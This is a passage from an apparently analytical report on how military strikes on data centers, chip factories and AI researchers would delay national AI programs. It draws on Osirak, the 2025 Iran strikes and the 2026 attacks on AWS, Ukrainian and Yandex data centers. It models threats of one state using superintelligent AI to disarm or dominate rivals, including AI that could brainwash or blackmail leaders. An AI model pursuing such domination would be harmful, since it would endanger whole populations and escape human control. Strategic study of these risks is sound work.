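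Chip factories take the longest to replace. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC began building its first factory in Arizona in 2021 and started volume production there in late 2024. Only one company, the Dutch firm ASML, makes the machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips. A wartime government could spend more and accept lower quality, but it could not easily get ASML to deliver faster. After an attack on Taiwan, every surviving chipmaker would be ordering from ASML at once.

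Shortages of smaller parts could also delay rebuilding. The American Security Project found that Chinese manufacturers regularly supply American technology companies with circuit boards, cooling equipment and optical transceivers, which carry data between machines. These supplies would presumably stop after a Chinese attack, and American companies would have to find other suppliers.

Concentrating compute in a few places makes the first attack easier but has little effect on the speed of recovery. In the strike model, an attacker can destroy most of a country's compute by hitting a few dozen sites. Several of these might need more than one successful attack, because a large campus has separate halls and power connections. The American Security Project argues that America's overlapping regulations slow construction and further concentrate the market, creating single points of failure. It recommends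 duplicate systems in distant regions for important work. A company with a complete second site would lose almost no time after the first attack, but it would have to buy twice as many chips, and most companies in a race would rather use those extra chips to get ahead.

### Why the same strike costs China and the United States different amounts

China would find it harder to slow the United States down than the reverse. The Astral Codex Ten essay puts American compute at about ten times China's. If the United States has 10 units and China has 1, China has to destroy nine tenths of American compute to draw level. If both countries had planned to triple their compute over the next year and still build everything they planned, the United States adds 20 units and China adds 2, which brings them to 21 and 3. The attack would have raised China's compute from a tenth of America's to a seventh, at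 the risk of nuclear war.

The strike model's author considers a preemptive Chinese attack almost infeasible. China would have to destroy many more targets than the United States would, with forces much less able to reach distant targets. Attacking the factories that supply the United States would also damage China's own program, because TSMC makes the Nvidia chips that Chinese companies import, legally and illegally, and that China relies on heavily. If the United States retaliated in kind, China would end up further behind than before it attacked.

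China would also recover more slowly from an American attack. In an essay on the US-China race in 2028, Anthropic credits democratic countries' lead in compute partly to export controls on chips. Anthropic competes with Chinese laboratories and has an interest in such controls, but the mechanism isn't in dispute. A country that can't freely buy replacement chips is nearer to the bottom row of the table than the top. Washington could also lengthen the delay by tightening the controls after a strike.

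These differences make an attack on American data centers look pointless as a way for China to catch up. They are a weaker argument against an attack meant to delay a particular project. If Chinese leaders believed that an American laboratory would complete a decisive system within months, a 4-month lag might matter to them even though it would soon disappear. Whether such a short lag could endanger either state depends on what the leading state can do with its new system in that time.

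China could also cause a long delay less directly, by invading or blockading Taiwan. This could stop most chip deliveries to the United States without any strike on American soil. China might do this for reasons unrelated to AI. It would lose chips too, but its own factories make less advanced ones, and its smaller AI industry needs fewer.

### What a strike on buildings leaves behind

Every scenario in the strike model destroys compute, either directly or by damaging the factories that supply it, but leaves AI models, research methods and researchers untouched. AI researchers mostly work in city offices far from the data centers, so even a strike without warning would kill few of them. Any copies of the model weights stored outside the attacked buildings would also survive.

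The methods also survive, so losing chips does not set a country all the way back to an earlier stage. A laboratory that drops to a tenth of its compute may have as many chips as it had two years ago, but it can still apply everything it has learned since. An attacker can't reverse that progress by destroying hardware, but can slow further progress by reducing the number of experiments researchers can learn from.

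The attacker may also have a copy of the weights. Wildeford and Delaney think China could very likely steal an American model today if it wanted to. A state that stole its rival's best model and then destroyed the rival's data centers would gain more than it would from either step alone, because both states would have the model but only the attacker would have working chips.

If the attacker killed or drove away the researchers instead, the chips would keep running but the methods would improve more slowly. If losing senior staff halved the rate of software progress for two years, methods would improve threefold in that time instead of ninefold. If chips and methods together had been multiplying capability by nine every year, the laboratory would end up six months behind. That is a longer delay than it would suffer from losing 90 percent of its chips, which would leave it less than one month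 behind after two years if deliveries continued.

Historical evidence also suggests that research recovers more easily from losing facilities than from losing people. In "Bombs, Brains, and Science", a 2016 article in the *Review of Economics and Statistics*, the economist Fabian Waldinger compared two shocks to German and Austrian science. After 1933 the Nazi government dismissed Jewish and politically unwelcome scientists, and during the war Allied bombing destroyed university buildings. Some departments lost many scientists but few buildings, and others the reverse. Waldinger found that, in the short run, losing 10 percent of its scientists reduced a department's output about four times as much as losing 10 percent of its facilities. The effect of bombing on output did not last, but departments that had lost scientists were still producing less decades later. Losing the most eminent scientists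 reduced output the most.

This is good evidence that research teams are hard to rebuild, though it probably overstates the case for AI. Physicists, chemists and mathematicians of the 1930s needed much less equipment than AI researchers do, and a mathematician could keep working after a bomb hit the department. AI researchers without chips can test very few of their ideas. German universities also lost their scientists permanently, and their government interfered with hiring. An AI laboratory could recruit from competitors that the attacker had missed.

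An attacker would also struggle to choose its targets. Outsiders can see a data center from a satellite, but they can't easily tell which of a few thousand employees would be hardest to replace. People move between companies and take what they know with them. Fear might have a wider effect than the killings, since civilian researchers can resign and those from abroad can go home. But it might also drive the rest into a guarded government program, where they would be harder to reach.

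AI may be slow to replace a team's unwritten knowledge. Pimpale argues in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that much of the work of turning military prototypes into working products depends on process knowledge that nobody has written down, which makes it hard to train an AI system to do it. The same is likely true of the work engineers do to keep a chip factory's yield high, so if an attack killed a factory's staff, production could take longer to recover than the machines take to repair.

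AI research may be easier to automate because so much of it takes place in code and leaves a record. As AI systems take over more of a laboratory's experiments, the laboratory will lose less time if its researchers are killed and more if it loses the chips those systems run on.

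## What strikes on reactors and data centers have set back

Researchers can model how long an attack would delay an AI program, but no one has been able to test these models against an attack on a leading AI laboratory. The closest evidence comes from strikes on other facilities that are not themselves weapons. The oldest cases are strikes on nuclear plants that had not yet produced a weapon. An unfinished nuclear program resembles AI research more than a finished missile does, because its value lies in what it will produce years later. In 2026, armed forces also began to hit data centers.

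### Osirak and the program that followed

On 7 June 1981, eight Israeli F-16s destroyed Osirak, a French-supplied research reactor near Baghdad that had not yet started operating. Israel feared Iraq would use it to make plutonium for a bomb. Iraqi leaders already knew the site was a target, because Iranian aircraft had attacked it in September 1980 and caused minor damage. Iraq, which was at war with Iran, did not attack Israel to protect the reactor and did not retaliate after losing it.

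France never rebuilt the Osirak reactor after Israel bombed it, so Iraq lost it for good. Whether the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb is much less clear. The political scientist Dan Reiter argued in a 2005 article in the *Nonproliferation Review* that Osirak was a poor route to a weapon, because French technicians would have worked at the site, international inspectors would have visited it, and France controlled the fuel. If Iraq could not have diverted plutonium without someone noticing, the raid removed a smaller danger than Israel believed.

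In "Revisiting Osirak", a 2011 article in *International Security* that drew on new Iraqi sources, Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found that the raid had mixed effects. Iraq had been exploring its nuclear options without a dedicated weapons program, and the attack led Saddam Hussein to start one in secret. He released the physicist Jafar Dhia Jafar from detention to help lead it. The program turned to enriching uranium, which was technically harder and slower than using a reactor. Despite the slower method and a great deal of waste, Iraq was on the threshold of a weapon ten years later.

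The raid therefore left Iraq with a longer route to a bomb but a stronger reason to pursue one. Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi scientist who defected, said the program grew from about 400 people to 7,000. Other Iraqi scientists have disputed much of his testimony, but even a smaller increase could more than make up for the harder route. For example, if the new method took five times as much work and the program grew tenfold, it would finish in half the time, assuming that speed rose in proportion to staff. Real programs don't speed up that much, and Iraq's was badly run, which is one reason nobody can say whether the bomb would have come sooner without the raid.

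People who consider the raid a success point out that Iraq still had no bomb when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. They also doubt that Saddam would have tolerated inspectors indefinitely. Both points are reasonable, but they depend on guesses about what he would have done with a working reactor.

The raid also made Iraq hide its work. The Gulf War Air Power Survey, a study commissioned by the US Air Force, found that American planners had two nuclear targets on their list before the 1991 war. Inspectors later uncovered more than twenty sites.

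An attack on a leading AI program would probably spur it less than the strike on Iraq's reactor spurred Iraq's nuclear program. Iraq could multiply its effort because that effort had been so small, whereas the largest AI companies already spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year. A country with a small AI program and money to spare would be closer to Iraq's position.

Syria reacted differently from Iraq when Israel destroyed a reactor in its eastern desert in September 2007. Syria had been building the reactor with North Korean help. It did not retaliate, cleared the ruins and is not known to have started another. It had much less expertise of its own than Iraq, so it had less to rebuild with. A country that depends on imported AI chips and foreign engineers might recover as slowly for the same reason.

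### Iran's nuclear sites since June 2025

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear program on 13 June 2025. It bombed the enrichment plant at Natanz and killed leading nuclear scientists. Nine days later the United States struck Natanz again, along with a complex at Isfahan and the Fordow enrichment plant, which lies under a mountain. President Trump said that night that the attack had "completely and totally obliterated" the enrichment sites. Within two weeks, official estimates of the damage ran from months to many years:

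| Who made the estimate | Estimate |
|---|---|
| US Defense Intelligence Agency, in a leaked early assessment | A delay of a few months |
| Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Some enrichment could resume within months |
| John Ratcliffe, director of the CIA | Key facilities would take years to rebuild |
| The Pentagon's chief spokesman | A delay of one to two years, probably closer to two |
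| Israel Atomic Energy Commission | A delay of many years |

Some of these estimates are compatible because they are for different tasks. Grossi was talking about getting a few groups of centrifuges running, while Ratcliffe was talking about rebuilding whole plants. A country can restart a small part of its program long before it has replaced everything it lost.

The small part of the program might be enough for a bomb. Before the attacks, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, close to the level used in weapons. By the IAEA's measure, that was enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. A few trucks could carry it. If it survived, Iran would need only a modest hidden plant to finish enriching it, and losing the large halls would matter much less. Losing a data center likewise matters less to an AI program if its model weights are saved, and weights, unlike uranium,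 can be copied.

Iran had time to move nuclear material and equipment out of Fordow, because the United States bombed the site nine days after Israel's first attack. On the day of that attack, Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, told the IAEA that Iran would take special measures to protect its nuclear material and equipment. Iran restricted inspections after the war, and in November 2025 the IAEA reported that it still could not verify what had happened to the enriched uranium. Araghchi said that month that Iran was not enriching anywhere because of the attacks, but outsiders could not properly check that either. The bombing had delayed the program but also made it harder to monitor.

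By December, the American government had softened its language, claiming in the White House's National Security Strategy only that the strikes had "significantly degraded" Iran's program.

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026. They struck command centers, air defenses and missile sites, and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, according to Business Standard's *Amazon Web Services' data centres in UAE, Bahrain damaged by drone strikes*. It is now impossible to know how quickly Iran would have rebuilt if left alone. The new war began eight months after the earlier strikes, a third of the way into the two-year delay that the Pentagon thought those strikes had gained. The United States and Israel had other reasons for going to war, but the earlier delay had not convinced them that it was safe to wait.

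Iran retaliated for both attacks. In June 2025 it fired missiles at Israel and at an American air base in Qatar. In 2026 its drones also hit data centers, a new kind of target.

### Amazon's data centers in the Gulf

On 1 March 2026, the day after the war began, drones hit two Amazon facilities in the United Arab Emirates, and another drone damaged a facility in Bahrain by exploding nearby. Tom's Hardware's *Drones attack several AWS Middle East region data centers amid Iran war* (2026) reported that it was not yet clear whether Iran had targeted the facilities. Iranian state media later said the Bahrain strike was deliberate.

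The best record of what happened is the updates that Amazon's cloud division, AWS, posted on its public status page throughout. According to AWS (2026), the first strike in the Emirates started a fire, and the fire department cut power to the building and its generators. Water used to put out fires caused more damage.

AWS divides each region into availability zones, which each contain one or more data centers and should not all fail together. Its region in the Emirates had three zones. Amazon designed its main storage service to survive the loss of any one zone, and the service kept working normally after the first strike. About 17 hours later a second zone lost power, and the service began to fail across the region.

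This kind of backup works well against accidents. If each zone has a 1 percent chance of a long outage in a given year and the causes are unrelated, the chance of losing two or more of three is about 3 in 10,000. It works less well against attacks, because an enemy that can send a drone to one site can usually send drones to the others. A laboratory that keeps its copies in three buildings around one city has the same weakness.

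On the first day, AWS expected recovery to take several hours. By the next day its estimate was at least a day, and on 30 April it was several months. On 15 September AWS announced that it could not restore access to anything hosted only in the zone that drones had hit first, or only in Bahrain. It was still replacing equipment in the Emirates and promised an update on Bahrain in early 2027. By then the Bahrain region will have been down for at least eight months.

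Construction speed alone probably doesn't explain this, since Amazon has plenty of money and engineers. AWS had already warned customers in March that conditions in the region remained "unpredictable", and few owners will install new machines where another drone may destroy them. An estimate of rebuilding time that assumes peace after the first strike could therefore be too short.

Customers recovered much faster than the buildings did. AWS said in September that most of its customers in the Emirates had been able to resume work in other regions by restoring backups or copying data they could still reach. Mint distinguishes restoring a service, which a company can do elsewhere, from recovering data that existed only in the damaged building.

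Bahrain also shows what people do when they expect to lose a data center. After the first damage in March, AWS advised its customers there to leave. Khaleej Times' *Amazon AWS unable to restore access to Bahrain* (2026) reports that most had done so before April, when disruption to a second zone made the whole region unavailable. They had weeks of warning that their data might be destroyed, and they used the time to copy it. Copying data is the least dangerous response to the pressure to act before an attack, but these customers were companies and had no military option. The evacuation also saved only data, because Amazon's computers stayed in Bahrain, exposed to further attacks.

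### Russian strikes on Ukraine's data centers

Russia began a campaign against Ukrainian data centers and telecommunications sites in mid-September 2026, in the fifth year of its full-scale war. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, linked the campaign to Russian setbacks on the battlefield and assessed that the Kremlin was looking for "alternative defeat mechanisms", according to NV's *Russia intensifies strikes on Ukraine’s digital infrastructure* (2026). Russia's defense ministry gave a narrower reason, claiming that the sites it hit provided Ukraine's armed forces with fast internet, according to Xinhua's *Russian Defense Ministry says strikes hit data centers serving Ukrainian military* (2026). Neither explanation concerns AI that Ukraine might build later.

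The damage to civilians was easier to see. According to The Kyiv Independent's *Russian strikes on Kyiv data centers disrupt operations*, a strike on 23 September cut off internet access for around 100,000 households in and around Kyiv. The next day Russia destroyed a data center used by the hosting company MiroHost, which could not tell its customers when service would return.

Russia damaged a Datagroup data center in Kyiv on 25 September, but Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a ‘mandatory digital detox’* (2026) reports that the company kept all its services running from backup sites. Cosmonova's data center, also in Kyiv, had to shut down after a second hit on 26 September, and several television channels lost their broadcasts. Anatolii Frolenkov of the internet exchange 1-IX told The Kyiv Independent that companies can limit the effect of a strike by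 duplicating equipment and spreading it out, including outside Ukraine. Many have not done so because it is expensive.

President Zelensky said on 25 September that the government would better protect data centers. Ukraine began moving some of its digital infrastructure underground and also retaliated.

### Yandex, Sberbank and Russia's AI chips

Ukrainian drones struck three data centers belonging to Yandex, Russia's largest technology company, within four days. Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» рассказал, как проходило восстановление после атак ВСУ на ЦОДы* (2026) dates the attacks to 8 October at Sasovo, 9 October at Kaluga and 11 October at Vladimir. The Sasovo data center stands on the grounds of a machine-tool plant that supplies the arms industry, and The Kyiv Independent's *Russia's largest Yandex data center reportedly hit in drone attack* notes that either could have been the target. The two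 later strikes on Yandex make the data center the more likely target.

Yandex had lost all or part of most of its five large data centers. A person familiar with its systems told the Russian news outlet The Bell that the company could cope with losing one, would have serious problems after losing two, and might be unable to run its core services after losing three, according to UA.News' *Drone strikes could have disabled all three of Yandex's supercomputers*.

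Services failed for many users but mostly came back within weeks. Payments, maps, food delivery and other companies' websites had outages, and Yandex's taxi drivers took orders by telephone and received addresses by text message. ServerNews' *Суперкомпьютеры «Яндекса» не пострадали от атак беспилотников и заработают на других площадках* (2026) reports that Yandex moved its key systems to reserve sites it had already prepared, and that the government helped it find more. Its engineers opened a new cloud zone in 13 days, which Vedomosti says usually takes months. Access to the key services did not return until late October.

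Yandex recovered 97.16 percent of its cloud customers' data. It admitted that the rest is lost because the strikes damaged the equipment too badly and the affected customers had no backups on the platform (Meduza, *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data*, 2026). Customers who had used its backup tools lost nothing. Yandex has now turned on backup, previously optional, by default for new virtual machines.

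These figures show how Yandex restored service to its customers, but little about what happened to its AI research. Yandex had two of its three supercomputers in Sasovo and the third in Vladimir, and used all three to train models, including its language model YandexGPT.

Accounts of the supercomputers' condition conflict. UA.News' *Ukrainian strikes have set back the development of AI in Russia* (2026) relays an investigation by the science outlet T-invariant, which concluded that all three were out of service indefinitely. Yandex cools its servers with outside air, and T-invariant found that this had drawn soot into the racks and caused short circuits. It estimated that cleaning the servers could take up to half a year and replacing ruined chips under sanctions would take years. Yandex said later in October that the machines were undamaged and that it had moved them to new sites.

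Yandex was in a better position to know, and its statement came later. But it also had customers and investors to reassure, and it gave no date for restarting the machines. Even by its own account, the computers at Sasovo had been out of use for more than two weeks by then. The Free Press Journal's *Russian AI Giant Yandex Hit By Second Drone Strike In Two Days* cites an estimate by the state-controlled bank Sberbank that Russian developers were already six to nine months behind American and Chinese ones. If soot had stopped Yandex's training for half a year and the company could not make up the time, it would have fallen 12 to 15 months behind. If Yandex is right, it probably lost weeks or a few months of training.

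Yandex could do some training on its ordinary servers, but it probably had few to spare. Before the strikes, Valery Stromov, who runs its voice-assistant business, said that an automatic system lent servers to model training at night, when traffic fell (quoted in CNews, *Суперкомпьютеры «Яндекса» уцелели после атак БПЛА. Их разворачивают в новых локациях*, 2026). With much of its capacity damaged, Yandex would presumably have put customers' requests first, so training could have been disrupted for longer than the services outsiders could see.

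On 14 October a drone hit a Sberbank data center in Balakovo, in the Saratov region. Mint describes it as still under construction, which makes it the most similar of the 2026 targets to Osirak. An attack on such a site before the chips arrive destroys a building and some electrical equipment, but a later one may also destroy hardware that Russia can barely replace. The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026) notes that the country's AI industry was already struggling to find enough chips and electricity.

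Not every strike caused much disruption. A drone hit a data center of the social-media company VK on the night of 18 October, but VK said its services continued as normal.

Russian companies responded mainly by spreading their operations across more locations. TechRadar's *Yandex users may have lost their data for good following Ukraine strikes* reports that some had started moving operations abroad, according to two industry sources, and that interest in data centers in Kazakhstan had grown. Mint points out that Russia's rules on keeping data inside the country limit this option. Ukrainian companies, by contrast, can keep copies of their data in the European Union.

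### Whether any owner struck first to save a facility

None of the owners in these cases is known to have attacked first to save a facility. Iranian drones hit Amazon's sites after the United States and Israel had attacked Iran. Ukraine hit Yandex after Russia had spent weeks hitting Ukrainian data centers, and Zelensky, without claiming the strikes outright, said that "we always respond in mirror-like fashion". Both were retaliation within wars already under way. Israel's attacks on nuclear sites, by contrast, were meant to prevent a future weapon. Its raids on Iraq and Syria came when it was not actively fighting either country, and its June 2025 attack on Iran opened a new war.

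The threat of retaliation did not protect data centers either. Russia had good reason to expect more strikes on its own sites if it continued, but on 2 December it attacked a data center in Dnipro with drones. Russia's defense ministry said that Ukraine used the site to process intelligence and satellite images, according to CNews' *Поражен крупный центр обработки данных ВСУ* (2026). The extent of the damage is unknown. Countries at war seem willing to lose some computing power if they can deprive the other side of more.

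The absence of preemptive attacks is weak evidence that governments in this position will not strike first, because there are only six cases: Iraq, Syria, Iran, the Gulf states, Ukraine and Russia. Even if 39 percent of such governments would strike first, there would be about a one in twenty chance that none of the six did. The cases are also not independent, which weakens the evidence further.

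A bigger problem is that every case is on the list because someone attacked the facility. The list would miss a government that struck first to protect its facility and succeeded, because that government would have kept the facility and its war would appear to be about something else.

Fear for a facility that Israel could not fire as a weapon may have helped bring about its first strike in 1967. Egyptian reconnaissance aircraft flew over Israel's reactor at Dimona on 17 and 26 May, and the historian Avner Cohen, in *Israel and the Bomb* (1998), describes Israeli leaders' fear that Egypt would bomb it. Israel attacked Egypt on 5 June. Egypt had also massed troops in the Sinai and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships, and historians disagree about how much Dimona added to Israel's reasons for going to war.

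That strike could protect Dimona because the aircraft that threatened it were on known runways. Ukraine and Russia do not have this option against each other's drones, which crews can launch from trucks and open fields. A government that feared bombers or large missiles at fixed bases would be closer to Israel's position, so Ukraine's and Russia's behavior is not evidence that it would show restraint.

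The data centers were also much smaller and more ordinary than the leading AI data centers. The Kaluga site drew 63 megawatts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones strike largest data center in Russia*, about a sixteenth of the gigawatt that a single training run may soon need. Yandex's three supercomputers together had fewer than 4,000 Nvidia A100 chips, which went on sale in 2020, while leading laboratories train on clusters of more than 100,000 newer chips. A company can truck a few thousand chips to reserve sites within weeks, but moving a hundred thousand would be far harder.

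None of these attacks took place between two nuclear-armed states. Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, hit data centers in five regions of Russia, which has thousands, and Russia did not respond with a nuclear strike. Being in a nuclear-armed country therefore does not make a data center safe during a war. It may still make a rival far more reluctant to start a war, particularly if the rival has nuclear weapons and large data centers of its own to lose.

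## When lost time becomes lost security

A country that loses its data centers but keeps its model weights, researchers and armed forces can rebuild. It has lost time and money, which a state can usually bear. But AI systems increasingly help to build their successors, and if that process speeds up enough, a lead of a few months could give one state a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the ability to disarm or dominate all others. A rival still rebuilding its data centers might never get to use them.

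### How long a lead has to last

Suppose the leading power builds an AI system that can do the work of its best weapons scientists. It still needs time to turn this capability into the ability to disarm its rivals. That is its conversion time, *C*. The trailing power is *G* months behind, and an attack on its data centers delays it by another *D* months, so it builds an equivalent system *G* + *D* months after the leader. It stays safe if

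*G* + *D* < *C*

The condition assumes that the trailing power can protect itself as soon as it has the same capability. If it needs three more months to find and fix the weaknesses in its forces, those months should also be added to the left-hand side.

Let *G* be 6 and *D* be 12, so the trailing power catches up after 18 months. If *C* is 24, it catches up 6 months before the leader could disarm it, and the attack has only delayed it. If *C* is 9, the leader can disarm it 9 months before it catches up. Without the attack, it would have caught up with 3 months to spare and been safe.

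| Conversion time (*C*) | Trailing power if nobody attacks | Trailing power after a 12-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| Under 6 months | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Between 6 and 18 months | Safe | Unsafe |
| Over 18 months | Safe | Safe |

The attack makes a difference only in the middle row. In the top row, the trailing power was already too far behind for invulnerable data centers to save it. The middle row covers a range of *D* months, so a strike that causes a one-month delay would matter only if *C* were between 6 and 7.

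The leading power's lead offsets part of the delay. If the United States is 6 months ahead and loses 4, it is still 2 months ahead. If it loses 12, it is 6 months behind, and China could disarm it only if China's conversion time were shorter than 6 months.

When two countries on the same path reach each milestone *G* months apart, faster progress widens the difference between their systems at any given moment but does not by itself lengthen *G*. If AI research ran at ten times its former pace, a 6-month lead would contain as much progress as 5 years used to. A difference of that size might make disarming the rival much quicker, and so shorten *C*.

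### What retaliation does to the gap

The trailing power can also retaliate. If this delays the rival by *E* months, the gap becomes *G* + *D* − *E*. With *G* at 6 and both *D* and *E* at 12, the gap is 6 months, the same as before the war. *E* can also be smaller than *D*. With the same *G* and *D*, and *C* at 9, any *E* above 9 keeps the trailing power safe.

Suppose the trailing power strikes first and the rival retaliates. If each attack still sets its victim back 12 months, the gap is again 6 months. Striking first improves the result only if it weakens the rival's retaliation or if the same attack would achieve less later, and it starts a war that might otherwise not have happened. A state that fears a short *C* therefore needs forces that can survive an attack and then set back the rival's AI program, and the rival must know it has them.

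A counterstrike is equal if it delays the rival by the same amount of time. This is harder for China because the United States has more compute and can replace it faster. If an American attack delayed China by 12 months and China's reply delayed the United States by 4, the gap would be 14 months, which is too long if *C* is 9. China could cause a longer delay by hitting Taiwan's chip factories, but that would also raise its own *D*.

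Retaliation against data centers may achieve very little once the rival has crossed the threshold. The rival already has the model it needs and has probably copied the weights. Bombing its training site would delay the next model, but *E* now matters only if the attack slows the conversion. If *C* is 9 months and the rival is 5 months in, the victim has 4 months to disrupt the weapons factories and test ranges, or the chips that run the finished model.

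A late response is also useless. A government learns of a bombing within minutes, but it may not notice sabotage for months. If hackers quietly degrade a training run, the laboratory might spend most of a year looking for the fault in its own methods. By the time it found the intruder, the rival could have finished converting.

The remaining problem is that a rival might shield its own sites, which would bring *E* close to zero. A shield would probably take years to build. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that no one can currently defend an above-ground data center against hypersonic missiles, and that building one underground can take three to five times as long as ordinary construction. A missile defense designed by AI might arrive sooner, which would set a real deadline. Suppose the trailing power can delay its rival by 12 months today but by only 2 once the shield is ready. An exchange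 of attacks would leave a gap of 6 months if it happened now and 16 if it happened after the shield was ready. With *C* at 9, a trailing power that is sure war is coming would do better to fight before the shield is finished.

This is use-it-or-lose-it pressure in the strict sense, but it applies to the weapons aimed at the rival's data centers. The trailing power's own data centers are equally exposed in both cases.

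### Why conversion might take only months

The argument for a short *C* starts from AI systems that do AI research without people. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine a system that does world-class research at about 100 times human speed, and then 10,000 copies of it, equivalent to a million researchers in raw working hours. They don't assume that progress would speed up a million times, but they argue that even a tenfold speedup would fit a decade of AI development into one year.

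They expect the resulting system to speed up every kind of military innovation, and they distinguish two levels of advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its rivals while their nuclear deterrents still worked, for instance with a cyberweapon that suddenly destroyed a country's critical infrastructure. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could overcome the deterrents too. It might make the oceans transparent and find every missile submarine, locate every mobile launcher on land, or build a missile defense that stops any missiles the enemy has left.

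Many AI researchers expect a speedup of roughly this size. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts. More than half of participants gave at least even odds that technology would develop over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. The forecast is about technology in general, and AI researchers have no special knowledge of how long a navy takes to install sensors across an ocean.

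That difference matters because a state has to design a weapon and then build it. Suppose human scientists would need 10 years to find a way to track submarines, and building and placing the sensors would take another 3. If AI makes the research ten times faster, the design takes 12 months, but *C* is still 48 months. If AI makes it a hundred times faster, *C* only falls to about 37 months. To get *C* down to 9 months, the state would have to speed up its factories and shipyards nearly as much as its laboratories. A software weapon would avoid most of the construction time. If it needed the same 10 years of human research, AI made that research ten times faster, and deployment took a month, *C* would be 13 months.

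Katzke and Futerman examine the assumption behind the race, that the first state with superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage. For this to be true, they argue, military capability would have to leap ahead very rapidly, and the new system would have to undermine nuclear deterrents. If the improvement came gradually, other states could keep up with their own projects, or see the danger early and interfere. In this report's terms, a decisive advantage requires *C* to be shorter than the time a rival needs to catch up or intervene.

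They argue that anyone who believes in a short *C* should also expect rivals to act on it, though they don't claim that these conditions hold. A trailing state might decide that a cyber, conventional or even tactical nuclear attack on data centers and chip factories could stay limited, and that this risk was better than permanent insecurity. They also describe a dilemma for the leader. If rivals can steal its research, they will keep *G* small and the lead will not last. But security good enough to stop the theft removes their peaceful way of catching up and gives them more reason to attack.

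### Why it might take years

The political scientist James Fearon makes the best case for a long *C* in his chapter of Kreps and colleagues. He argues that a state could escape nuclear deterrence only with a first strike that destroys all of its enemy's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defense against them. He thinks AGI, which he deliberately defines to include superintelligence, is unlikely to provide either.

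The first strike would have to find and destroy several submarines at the same moment, along with mobile launchers, bombers and any hidden stores of weapons. Suppose a state has 20 such targets and the attacker has a 95 percent chance of destroying each. If the chances are independent, the attacker gets all 20 only 36 percent of the time. At 99 percent per target it still fails nearly one time in five, and a single surviving submarine can destroy several cities. (One discovery that exposed every submarine would make the chances rise together, which is why a transparent ocean is the most worrying of the possibilities that Hendrycks and colleagues list.)

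The attacker also couldn't rehearse, so thousands of sensors, missiles and people would have to work as intended the first time. Fearon doubts that any AI system could reliably estimate the odds of success for an operation that no one can test, and a leader who attacked would be risking the loss of cities on the basis of a simulation.

Meanwhile, the other side would respond, and Fearon thinks it would have many options even without AGI. It could deploy decoys, move its launchers at random and cut its command systems off from outside networks. It could also deliver weapons by routes that missile defenses don't cover. One example is Russia's nuclear-powered Poseidon torpedo, which he traces partly to worries about American missile defense. Another is smuggling small bombs into the enemy's country in advance. Each countermeasure gives the leader a new problem to solve, so the victim partly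 controls *C*. Some of these measures would be dangerous in themselves, and Fearon accepts that a government might be slow to adopt them.

He also argues that a cyberattack could disable a country's nuclear command system only until the country restored it. To disarm the country permanently, the attacker would have to follow up with a physical attack or overthrow the government, which would again be slow and uncertain.

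Fielding new weapons also takes time. It requires building factories, training crews and settling disputes between military services, and Fearon expects this to delay the use of nearly every AI-generated idea. In the same volume, Mueller assumes that major economies and militaries would need more than a few years after AGI arrives to integrate it widely. This assumption implies a far longer *C* than 9 months, though a state in a hurry might need only one or two weapons.

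The United States is the only state that has ever held a revolutionary weapon alone, and it didn't turn its lead into a lasting advantage. It tested a nuclear bomb in July 1945, 49 months before the Soviet Union did. In May 1949 a committee of American officers under Hubert Harmon concluded that the planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender. But the United States had built its bombs slowly and had sent most of its army home. A government that knew its lead would last only a few months would hurry more.

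Fearon's argument is weakest against AI systems imagined to have the greatest powers. He considers an AI system that could brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders, and admits that he doesn't know what could be done about it. He argues that if we can assume AI is capable of anything the laws of physics allow, we can't say anything useful about policy. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat isn't improbable just because it is hard to conceive of. They suggest that guessing whether superintelligence could defeat a nuclear deterrent might be like gorillas guessing how humans could defeat them.

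Neither side can settle that dispute with evidence. Fearon has the better argument about weapons that must be physically built, since faster thinking does little to speed up steel production, crew training or testing.

Fearon's argument also allows for smaller losses. He accepts that better targeting could help China disable American forces in the Western Pacific at the start of an attack on Taiwan. Conversion might take much less time for that purpose than for disarming the United States. A state that fell behind could therefore lose a war over Taiwan while its nuclear deterrent still worked.

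### Acting on a mistaken estimate

Leaders will act on what they believe *C* to be, even if they are wrong. Rendall and colleagues point out that even unjustified worries about a disarming first strike might make states "quick on the trigger in a crisis". Suppose a government is 18 months behind and believes *C* is 9 months, when it is really 60. The government is in no danger of being disarmed, but it thinks it has less than a year to act.

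It might launch a preventive attack on the rival's AI program. It might also change how it handles its nuclear weapons, in which case the original nuclear argument applies again. If leaders think the rival can find their submarines, they will think they could lose the missiles on board by waiting. In the submarine example, the threshold for striking first was a 90 percent chance of attack. If the leaders come to believe that they would lose 150 instead of 100 in a surprise attack, the threshold falls to 60 percent, even if every submarine is as well hidden as before.

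Such a government might also automate part of the launch decision. Rendall and colleagues think this could appeal to weaker states that are losing ground, and they cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent. Fearon similarly worries less about a planned attempt at a disarming strike, which he considers unlikely, than about two frightened governments in an intense crisis or the first days of a war.

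Leaders may not believe that *C* is short. Superintelligence is still theoretical, and Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss it as science fiction. They also doubt that China is racing toward it, since they see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race. But they warn that American talk of a race could push China into one, and that clear signs of an intelligence explosion in a rival's laboratory would make preventive war more likely. One intelligence report could therefore reduce a government's estimate of *C* from decades to months in a few weeks.

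### What the 2026 evidence measures

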